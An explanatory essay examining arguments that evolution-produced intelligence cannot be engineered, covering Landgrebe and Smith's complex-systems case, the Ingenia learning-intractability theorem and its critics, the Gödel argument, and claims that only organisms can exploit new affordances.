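# Can Human Beings Build an Intelligence That Evolution Produced?

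## The argument and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do tasks that require thought in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether people can build one, and some doubters argue from biology. They point out that human intelligence evolved over a very long time without an engineer, and they argue that nobody can fully describe what evolution produced, let alone program it into a machine.

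In steps, the argument runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. People cannot write down the design that evolution produced.
3. A machine can do only what people have written into it.
4. Therefore people cannot build a machine with human-level intelligence.

The argument depends heavily on what "design", "cannot" and "written into" mean, and the people who argue over its conclusion often mean different things by them.

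### The terms

Natural selection, the part of evolution that fits creatures to their surroundings, requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose soot darkens the tree trunks where a mostly pale population of moths lives. Birds now spot pale moths more easily than dark ones, so the few dark moths leave more young, and after some generations most of the moths are dark. Nobody planned the dark wings. "Design" in the argument is therefore a figure of speech for the arrangement of parts that selection produced. For intelligence, those parts are a brain, the body it works with, and the genes from which both grow.

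An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a class of problems. Mind Matters (2024), an outlet that argues for human exceptionalism, adds the usual condition that the method must determine what happens at every step, leaving no judgement to the person or machine following it. For example, Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A program is an algorithm, such as Euclid's, written in a language that a computer can execute.

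Programs can get their behaviour in two different ways. One is from rules that people write one by one, and a program that makes decisions this way is called a written-rule system. For example, an office could filter its junk mail with a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if it contains the words "free prize" and the sender is not in the address book.

To build a trained system instead, the programmer gives every word a number, called a weight, which starts at zero. The program adds up the weights of the words in a message and treats the message as junk if the total passes 1. The programmer then feeds in ten thousand old messages that the staff have already sorted. Each time the program gets one wrong, it shifts the weights of the words in that message slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, "prize" might have a weight of 0.8 and "minutes" a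 weight of minus 0.3, and no person picked either number. The large language models behind today's chatbots combine billions of weights in far more elaborate ways, but their behaviour also comes from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted.

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, does not count programs that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" as AI systems, and it names the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems.

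### Reproducing what evolution made

The conclusion does not follow from the stated premises. If people cannot write down evolution's design, and a machine can do only what people have written into it, then no machine will run on evolution's design. But a machine might still reach human-level intelligence on some other design. The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that human-level intelligence requires the design that evolution produced.

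In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible, on the premise that the only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. The computer scientist Rapaport rejects this premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He takes the aim to be a machine functionally equivalent to the brain, which need not be a re-creation of it. They disagree partly about what would count as reproducing the brain's design, which could mean at least four things.

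One way to design an intelligence is to write out the finished mind as rules covering everything a person knows and every way a person reasons, like the clerk's junk-mail rule but on an enormous scale. The argument sounds most natural if this is what design means. The claim that people cannot write the design down is also easiest to believe in this case, because people recognise faces and catch the tone of a remark without being able to say how they do it.

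Another is to copy a brain. Someone who photographs a page in an undeciphered script can reproduce it without understanding it. Similarly, a laboratory that could record every relevant part of a brain might rebuild the mechanism in software while nobody knew why it worked. The difficulty would then lie in measuring the design, and how much a laboratory would have to measure is disputed. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, say an exact physical simulation would require the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asks only for enough internal detail to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. These standards are very different, and a defender of the argument has to say which one intelligence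 requires.

Engineers might also re-run the process that produced intelligence instead of designing it themselves. Artificial evolution is a computer search that copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the better ones. The people who set it up write the procedure for copying and changing designs and the test for which are better, but they don't write the resulting designs. So even if people can't write the design of an intelligence, that alone doesn't prevent this approach from working. Someone who still expects it to fail needs another reason, perhaps the length of the history the computer would have to repeat, or the luck that history may have needed.

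The remaining possibility is to build something different that does the same work, as an aeroplane does some of the work of a bird's wings without feathers. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system, which means reproducing what it does, from emulating it, which also means reproducing how it does it, step by step. Two programs can both sort a list of names, one by repeatedly picking out the earliest name that remains, the other by swapping neighbours until no pair is out of order. Each simulates the other because they produce the same sorted list, but neither emulates the other. If simulation is enough for intelligence, it matters little that nobody can write down evolution's design. The argument then depends entirely on the unstated premise, which the first two premises don't support. The fact that evolution made one intelligent thing is not evidence that there is only one way to make such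 things.

### Four senses of "cannot"

The word "cannot" is just as ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means that something would be a contradiction, as in "a bachelor cannot be married." Artificial intelligence would be contradictory in this sense if "intelligence" were defined as a capacity that only evolution can produce. The conclusion would then be true by definition, but we could not use it to predict what machines will be able to do.

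Mathematics can also show that something is impossible when the meanings of the words alone do not. The standard cases are tasks that provably no algorithm can do. Mind Matters gives the example of deciding whether a statement in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", follows from given premises. A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if the statement follows, but no program gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. Results like this hold for all future computers of the ordinary kind. To conclude that AGI is impossible, however, one must also show that human beings can do the task reliably, or that their intelligence depends on something that does it.

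A task may be possible in principle and still require too much computation. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, discusses a worry of this sort and treats it as more serious than the better-known appeals to exotic physics. The worry involves a number, Ω, whose first *n* binary digits hold in compressed form the answers to 2<sup>*n*</sup> problems of a kind that no algorithm can solve in general. Thirty digits would cover about a billion of them. Evolution, with its enormous computational power, could have packed something like Ω into human genes, where it would now guide human reasoning. A short program, however well designed, might then take far too long to evolve to the same point. Hutter notes that engineers could add the missing information from the genes or from the structure of the brain, but they would then be copying the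 part that mattered and would have to give up hope of a simple formal definition of intelligence.

Something is impossible in the weakest sense if nobody can do it with present methods. Landgrebe and Smith call this technical impossibility, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it takes in. That example became partly outdated in December 2022, the year their book appeared, when a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its beams had delivered to it, though far less than the whole facility drew from the grid.

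Landgrebe and Smith also list physical impossibility, which applies to anything that would violate the laws of physics. The argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, so intelligence as such is physically possible.

The argument's conclusion can be no stronger than the "cannot" in its premises. If people cannot write down the design with present methods, it follows at most that they cannot build the machine with present methods, so "beyond human capability" overstates the result. Rapaport makes this objection to Landgrebe and Smith, who say in their book that they mean mathematical impossibility. He thinks they show only that current mathematical techniques are inadequate. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith grant that a brain's dynamics might be computable if someone knew them, but argue that nobody can obtain a model of them. They still conclude that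 no machine will ever have general intelligence. That conclusion requires a reason to think people will never be able to obtain the model, and the evidence bearing on that differs from the evidence about what is computable.

### What people write into a machine

The premise that a machine can do only what people have written into it gets the least defence of the stated premises, probably because it sounds like a plain fact about computers. The argument still depends heavily on it, because without it the other two premises show at most that intelligence will not come from a person writing a design.

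Taken strictly, the premise means that a person has written the rule for every kind of decision a machine makes. A thermostat fits this description. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, in American Scientist, ranks such automata lowest among machines because they adjust what they do in response to sensor feedback but never learn a new action from it. The clerk's junk-mail rule also fits, but the trained filter does not, since nobody wrote the 0.8 for "prize" and the programmer may be unable to say why it is not 0.6.

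Taken loosely, the premise means that whatever a computer does follows from its program and the data it is given. That is true of the trained filter and of every other computer in ordinary use. But only the strict reading supports the conclusion, because on the loose one "what people have written" includes methods for finding things that people have not written. Someone can accept the premise in the loose sense, agree that nobody will ever write down evolution's design, and still expect an engineer to write down a process that finds that design or another as good.

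In a more careful version of the argument, a machine's abilities cannot exceed what people can supply to it, whether rules, examples or tests of success. If evolution gave people tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words, and no record contains it either, then a machine has nothing to learn it from. Landgrebe and Smith now argue along these lines. They deny that people can write an adequate model or find one with an optimisation procedure. They also say that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that they think underlies the rest. The junk-mail filter is not a counterexample to this version, but this version is a claim about what data contain and what learning can extract from them, rather than a plain fact about computers. It could be true of some abilities and false of others.

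### The live claim and the main positions

None of this casts doubt on weak or narrow AI. (Some philosophers instead use "weak AI" to mean a machine that acts intelligently but has no mind.) Rapaport and his opponents agree that programs already play games, interpret images and process language. Landgrebe and Smith call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided that people review the output carefully. AI systems have become less specialized since Rapaport wrote in 2023 that a typical narrow system does only the one task its makers designed it for. A single trained system now writes software, translates, and answers questions in law and medicine. The two sides still disagree about whether any machine can have the whole range of human ability, including the ability to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for.

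The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose proposal gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, probably through machine learning, artificial evolution or brain emulation rather than by programming a mind directly. Shulman and Bostrom object that such inferences neglect an observation selection effect, since anyone who can ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. They look for ways to repair the inference.

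Some researchers deny that humans can build such an intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that algorithms cannot set their own goals. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object may offer a creature, such as using a stone as a hammer, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that computers can run only mathematical models, and that no such model predicts the behaviour of a complex system like the brain well enough for engineering.

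## The case that mathematics rules it out

Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI, so no later invention could make it possible. In their view, nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics and that computers may keep getting faster, but they think neither fact helps, because nobody can turn those laws into a usable mathematical model of a brain.

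### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

In the foreword to their book they give a simplified form of the argument:

- A1. To build an AGI, people would need technology at least as intelligent as human beings.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and the rest of the nervous system) in software.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
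- B2. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. A1 follows from the argument's definition of AGI, which is slightly wider than the usual one because it also includes a machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. B4 follows from the three premises before it. The dispute is therefore about whether emulation is the only way to build AGI (A2), whether emulation needs prediction (B1), whether every predictive model fails for complex systems (B2), and whether the brain is a complex system (B3).

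Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean much more than a system with many parts. The philosopher Simon (2023) lists the seven features they give in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, and five of the seven can be seen by comparing the solar system with a living cell. An astronomer can predict the planets' paths from their masses, positions and velocities, and the set of planets stays the same. In a cell, the parts have different roles, and how two parts interact depends on what each of them is (element-dependent interactions). Parts come and go, and the kinds of interaction change too (evolutionary character). The border between the cell and its surroundings keeps shifting (context-dependence). All four basic forces of physics act together (force overlay), and a steady supply of energy keeps the cell from settling into equilibrium (drivenness).

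The other two features directly affect forecasting. A system is non-ergodic if averaging over the states it could be in does not reveal the path it will take. It is chaotic if a small difference at the start can grow into a large one.

Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. Rapaport points out that this makes B2 true almost by definition. The argument then depends entirely on B3, because calling the brain complex already means that nobody can model it that well. If the seven features are the definition instead, B3 becomes quite plausible, although Simon notes that researchers still debate how much chaos a healthy brain contains. It may operate near the border between order and chaos. But B2 then requires a proof that no model of any kind can handle a system with the seven features, and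 Rapaport finds none in the book. He adds that Thurner, Hanel and Klimek, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority, call these systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible by nature.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Landgrebe and Smith compare building an AGI with building a perpetual motion machine. They regard the hope that new mathematics will make AGI possible as empty, like the hope that new physics will make perpetual motion possible. They argue that a mathematics able to model the brain would require discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who had tried to model complex systems, concluded that no such advance would ever come. Landgrebe and Smith also see no proposal for one in current mathematics or physics.

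The comparison is weak because no law as well established as the conservation of energy forbids an intelligent machine. A machine that did work forever without fuel would break that law, which physicists have tested in many ways. Rapaport contrasts their argument with the halting problem, which they give as an example of mathematical impossibility.

The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had written one, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The first program's answer would be wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith do not derive a contradiction of this kind from the idea of a model of the brain. They rely on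 the failure of the methods they review and on the judgement of eminent physicists, and they grant elsewhere in the book that mathematicians will discover new types of model.

Another of their examples weakens their case. The *n*-body problem asks how several objects move under one another's gravity, and Landgrebe and Smith point out that it has no analytical solution, roughly a formula that gives the answer directly. Engineers instead compute the motion in small steps and correct the course along the way. Simon cites two NASA missions, DART, which hit an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample of another, as signs that people who want an accurate enough approximation tend to find one. A spacecraft's path has few of the seven features, so these missions are poor evidence that approximation will work for a brain. But they show that a problem without an exact solution need not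 give engineers serious trouble.

### Predicting a brain and building one

Rapaport rejects A2 because a machine need only do what a brain does. He also asks whose brain the software would emulate, since there is no generic human brain. People differ widely in ability, and an AGI would only have to fall within the human range. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who concludes that nobody can get to the moon because no ladder can reach it.

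They do have a reason to expect other designs to fail. An AGI would have to work in a world full of complex systems, such as the weather, the stock market and human conversation. If a machine can deal with these only by modelling them, and no model of them is good enough, the machine will fail whether or not it resembles a brain.

Simon calls this the argument from coping, and he doubts that people cope as well as it assumes. Error-prone computer models are arguably the best tool people have for dealing with hurricanes, and a householder boarding up the windows relies on a much cruder picture of the storm. If such rough models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too. Otherwise people don't cope either, and an AGI need not do better than people. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith demand that the cars have the kind of reliability a mathematical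 proof provides, but Rapaport would compare their number of serious accidents with that of human drivers.

Landgrebe and Smith might instead make the weaker claim that people manage in a complex world because their brains are complex too, and that software is too simple to do the same. Simon answers that software can arguably have all seven features. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Another is a neural network during training, when its weights keep changing and their path can come close to chaos. Landgrebe and Smith stress that even a network trained using randomness behaves deterministically once it is in use. But a deterministic system can still be chaotic. A very small example shows this, as well as what is wrong with B1, the premise that emulation requires prediction.

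A rule with no randomness replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Applied repeatedly, starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.994 and about 0.022.

Suppose that someone wants to forecast the sequence but knows the starting number only to within 10<sup>−10</sup>. If *x* is written as sin²*θ*, then 1 − *x* is cos²*θ*, and the rule turns sin²*θ* into 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2<sup>33</sup>, or about 8.6 billion, and is nearly as large as the range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is worthless. Better measurement hardly helps, because cutting the initial error to 10<sup>−20</sup> adds only about 33 more steps.

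Yet anyone can pick another starting number and run another system of the same kind. The values will be different, but almost every starting number gives the same general pattern, in which the sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. So a person who can't say where one sequence will be after 40 steps can still make as many others as they like and say a good deal about how they will behave.

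Simon draws the same distinction for hurricanes. Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but modellers can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Living on as a computer copy may require a model of one particular brain, but building an AGI requires only a new system with human-level intelligence, which doesn't have to match any existing person thought for thought. Rapaport adds that people build steam engines and computers, even though Landgrebe and Smith themselves list both as examples of systems that escape full mathematical analysis.

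Landgrebe and Smith's premises also rule out artificial evolution, even though the people who run it need no model of a brain. Any program the search found would still run a mathematical model, and they hold that their argument covers every possible type of AI software. In a passage that Rapaport quotes from their book's section on brain emulation and machine evolution, they also argue from the nature of life. They argue that a machine has no living cells, so it cannot make the energy-carrying molecules that organisms need to survive and reproduce. To build a machine that could, engineers would have to model every working part of an organism, each of which is itself a complex system. Even an approximation would fail, they say, because its results would "deviate exponentially from reality".

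That exponential deviation looks like the doubling error in the small example. It ruins the forecast for one particular organism, but it doesn't stop anyone from making another of the same kind. The point about living cells would count against artificial evolution only if the candidates had to be alive. In a computer search they are data, which a program can copy without any metabolism. The search might still take far too much computation to find anything as capable as a brain, but that would be a practical limit, and these premises do not establish it.

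The small example understates the builders' difficulty, because whoever makes another sequence already knows the rule. Nobody knows the rule for a brain, and if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the seven features, a brain may not follow any short, fixed rule that people could discover. This part of their case still stands, and it is close to their 2026 position that nobody can obtain a model of the brain's dynamics. To reach their conclusion, they also need to show that people can neither write a good enough program nor find one by search or learning. Much of that depends on what a machine can learn from the data people can collect.

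In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argued that engineers have no distribution from which to sample adequate training material for language. What people mean depends on the setting and on their intentions at that moment, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones. They kept the core argument in the second edition, published in 2025, when chatbots built on large language models were already in wide use, and the book still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately in any given conversation, although he denied that it understands what it produces. If he is right about the responses, an unrepresentative sample of human conversation contains more of what a machine needs than Landgrebe and Smith first allowed.

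### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a formal proof about learning from data in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they assume for the sake of the proof that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. They argue that machine learning cannot find such a program in a realistic amount of time, because the problem is intractable.

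Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, and that number doubles each time *n* increases by one.

The proof features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as a tractable method has time for from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. A situation has *n* digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. From the examples, Ingenia has to find a program *A*, with a description no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

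Pr<sub>*s*∼*D*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

When a new situation comes up, *A* must choose a human-like behaviour more often than blind guessing would, by a margin of at least *ε*(*n*). Ingenia need only succeed with a probability of at least *δ*(*n*). Both *δ* and *ε* can be very small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Suppose that behaviours are ten binary digits long, which allows 1,024 of them, and that 64 are human-like in each situation. Guessing then succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program passes if it succeeds 6.26 per cent of the time.

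Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and they make it easier than real engineering in other ways too. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program certainly exists. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

They prove that it is intractable by showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast solution to a problem that has none. In that problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, each example pairs a string *x* of *n* digits with a single digit *y*, and exactly one of two things is true:

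- Some efficient program of at most a given size predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of at most that size, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup> and *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For large *n* this is practically the same as tossing a coin.

The task is to tell which of the two possibilities is true. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a proof by the computer scientist Hirahara (2022) that this is intractable, even though the possibilities are very far apart. Like most such results, the proof depends on assumptions about hard problems that computer scientists widely believe but nobody has proved.

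Now suppose that a fast learning method *M* for AI-by-Learning did exist. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings *x* as situations and the digits *y* as behaviours, and run *M* on a batch of examples. It returns a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does better than chance.

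If a perfect program exists, *M* has a fair chance on each run of finding one that beats a coin toss, so after enough runs it almost certainly will. If no program does better than chance, what *M* returns will pass the test only by a rare fluke. The answer is therefore almost always correct. If *M* is fast, all four steps are fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

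They conclude from it that any AI system people build in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even a single substantial capacity such as language. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing errors in exponentially many situations. They also do not think engineers could build the capacities separately and then combine them, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

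The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof concerns learning in general rather than learning human behaviour. In the first step, *M* receives examples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore assumes a method that can learn from every distribution a computer can efficiently sample, and shows that no such method exists. Ingenia needs a method for only one distribution, that of human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and most of what people write follows a grammar. The proof does not rule out a method that learns this one distribution. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic problem hard because problems of its type are hard in general, when its own structure may make it easy.

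He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can learn. The mathematics stays the same if the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, replace human behaviour in the proof. Learning to label these photographs should therefore be intractable too, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The reasoning also implies that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, when it is trivial.

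The 2012 network succeeded because it had a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. It was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns in every part of an image, and this suits photographs. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about AGI would have to rule out a similarly suitable bias for human behaviour. He does not claim that anyone has found such a bias or ever will.

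Defenders of the theorem can reply that it covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include many with no known connection to human behaviour, such as the output of cryptographic functions, which are designed so that nobody can work back to the input. A better defence starts from the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Human behaviour would then include the results of algorithms that no method can learn from examples. But people working with pen and paper write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. Most of the algorithms people actually carry out may also have been published already, perhaps as code in the training data. Guerzhoy allows that someone might repair the proof along these lines, but they would have to show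 that the unlearnable part of human behaviour exists and matters.

His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In a 2026 article on the use of AI in psychology, van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem to support the claim that AI systems cannot reliably approximate human thought and behaviour across domains. The theorem is about arbitrary distributions, so it does not support that claim unless someone shows that the result also holds for the distribution of human behaviour.

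Children are another reason to doubt that anyone will close the gap. If human thinking is computation, as the proof assumes, then a child is a computation that learns human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples. Evolution has given the child helpful biases, and unlike Ingenia, the child can also act and ask questions. Still, it would be odd if no possible method could learn human behaviour when children learn it within a few years.

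The theorem does refute one argument that AGI is inevitable. That argument assumes that a program for human-level intelligence exists and that machine learning can find any program given enough data. The second assumption is false, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. An optimist has to argue from the particular structure of human behaviour and the biases of particular learning methods, or else from some way of learning that does not imitate people. The theorem has little bearing on such learning, because its formula gives credit only for behaviour that humans might show. Even a very strong chess program would fail Ingenia's test if it found moves no human would consider.

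Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless state a broader conclusion, that creating human-level cognition is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026) challenges such broad claims in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process can do that tractably, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, and people are around to discuss it only because it did. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumptions. His argument does not refute the theorem itself, since evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour, but anyone who holds the broad conclusion must accept one of these two alternatives.

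### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A much older argument, if it worked, would make both modelling and learning irrelevant. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. This statement, usually called G, amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true and so can do something the system cannot. Since the same holds for any machine that reasons by such a system, they concluded that no machine of this kind can match a human mind. Penrose, as Guerzhoy notes, suggests that human thinking may be a kind of computation beyond what ordinary computers can do. The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if the system is consistent,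 meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Nobody has shown how a person could know that about a system rich enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent reasoner can prove.

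## The case that only living things can have general intelligence

Every general intelligence known so far belongs to a living thing, and Roli and colleagues argue that this is not a coincidence. In their view, general intelligence depends on finding new uses for the things around you, and only a creature with needs of its own can do that.

An affordance, as Roli and colleagues use the word, is a possible use that an object or situation offers to a creature. One of their examples is a car's engine block, which can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or a wine rack with bottles in the cylinder bores, and its corners can crack open a coconut. They call the number of uses indefinite rather than infinite, because what counts as a use depends on what a creature wants and can do, and both keep changing. One use also does not follow from another. Someone who knows that the block holds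 down paper cannot deduce that it will open a coconut, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard corners.

From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A general intelligence has to improvise, which means finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance or derive them from one another.
3. An algorithm works only with categories that its program and data already define, so it cannot deal with what nobody can list.
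4. Therefore algorithms cannot exploit new affordances as organisms do, and no algorithm will have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but their shapes determine all of those ways in advance. Someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can make things that no list of bricks and joints would include. Roli and colleagues conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable.

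### Listing uses and finding them

Finding one use for an object does not require a list of all its uses, even if, as is plausible, nobody can list them all. People and programs routinely produce new English sentences, though nobody can list every English sentence because there is no longest one.

Roli and colleagues could answer that uses, unlike sentences, have no grammar that fixes in advance what counts as one. Yet they describe all their own examples in sentences, and "crack a coconut on the corner of an engine block" is a new combination of old words. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10<sup>43</sup> strings of ten words, and among them are short descriptions of a great many uses that nobody has thought of. A program could print all the strings in order, but this would be useless in practice because nearly all of them are nonsense. The hard part is to pick out a promising use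 and check whether it works.

They also weaken their argument near the end of their paper by conceding that someone can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it left out. They claim only that the extending never ends. This means that every model misses some behaviour, but it does not follow that any single behaviour is missed by all models. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. To show that organisms do something no algorithm can do, they would need to prove that such a behaviour exists, or that no algorithm could keep making the extensions itself.

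They argue that an algorithm could not, because algorithms work by deduction, which only draws out what the premises already contain. This is true of the arithmetic in the trained junk-mail filter. But "this message is junk" does not follow from the total of the weights. It is a guess about the world, which may be wrong and which the next batch of sorted mail can correct. A program that receives new data is therefore not limited to what its programmer knew.

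Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply and consider a robot that can move about and learn. It has to open a coconut, and the only tool in reach is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it may bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot would know that this matters, when the block's sliding to the left does not. Opening the nut may take several steps, and no single step shows any progress, so they think the robot would have to rely on luck.

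This is a serious difficulty. Suppose the robot has 50 possible actions at each step and exactly one sequence of four opens the coconut. Random attempts will take 50<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 million, tries on average, whereas 200 tries would be enough if something told the robot after each step whether it was on the right track. Each additional step makes the random search 50 times longer. But the search is still possible, and it is this long only because the robot starts out knowing nothing. A person would know that coconuts crack and that engine blocks are hard, and would think of using the block to crack the coconut. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program can also find this use if it has those facts and a rule that hard, sharp corners break breakable things.

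Roli and colleagues answer that the use in such a case is not new, because it was implicit in what the programmers supplied, and so the program has discovered nothing. They say much the same of trained systems, whose categories come implicitly from the training set-up and from a measure of success that people chose. But the person with the coconut also combined things they already knew. If "implicit" covers whatever a system can work out from its data, then nothing an algorithm finds will ever count as new, and the claim places no limit on what machines can do. If the word means something narrower, counterexamples could refute the claim. Roli and colleagues chose mathematical discovery as a case of insight that is not algorithmic, but the neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, writes of AI's "staggering advances in mathematics".

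### Three differences between organisms and algorithms

The affordance argument therefore needs support from some other difference between organisms and algorithms, and Jaeger offers three. He begins with seven marks of general intelligence from a 2020 work by Roitblat: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and creating new ways to represent what one has learned. Jaeger thinks people can properly formalise only the first three, and only the part of learning that can be stated explicitly.

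The main difference Jaeger sees between living things and algorithms is that living things make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats and builds the cell's membrane. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by moving substances through the membrane. Biologists call this arrangement, in which the parts of a process keep producing one another, organisational closure. Jaeger argues that goals come from this closure. A cell must keep making itself or die, so it has the goal of staying alive even though nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from the people who write, train or use it.

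Organisms also have no division between hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that the same computer can run any program. In a cell, the genes carry instructions for making the enzymes that read them. These instructions are incomplete, because they do not spell out the physical process by which a protein folds. Jaeger infers that organisms interact with their surroundings far more directly than a program can, since a program needs sensors and motors that somebody else has connected to it.

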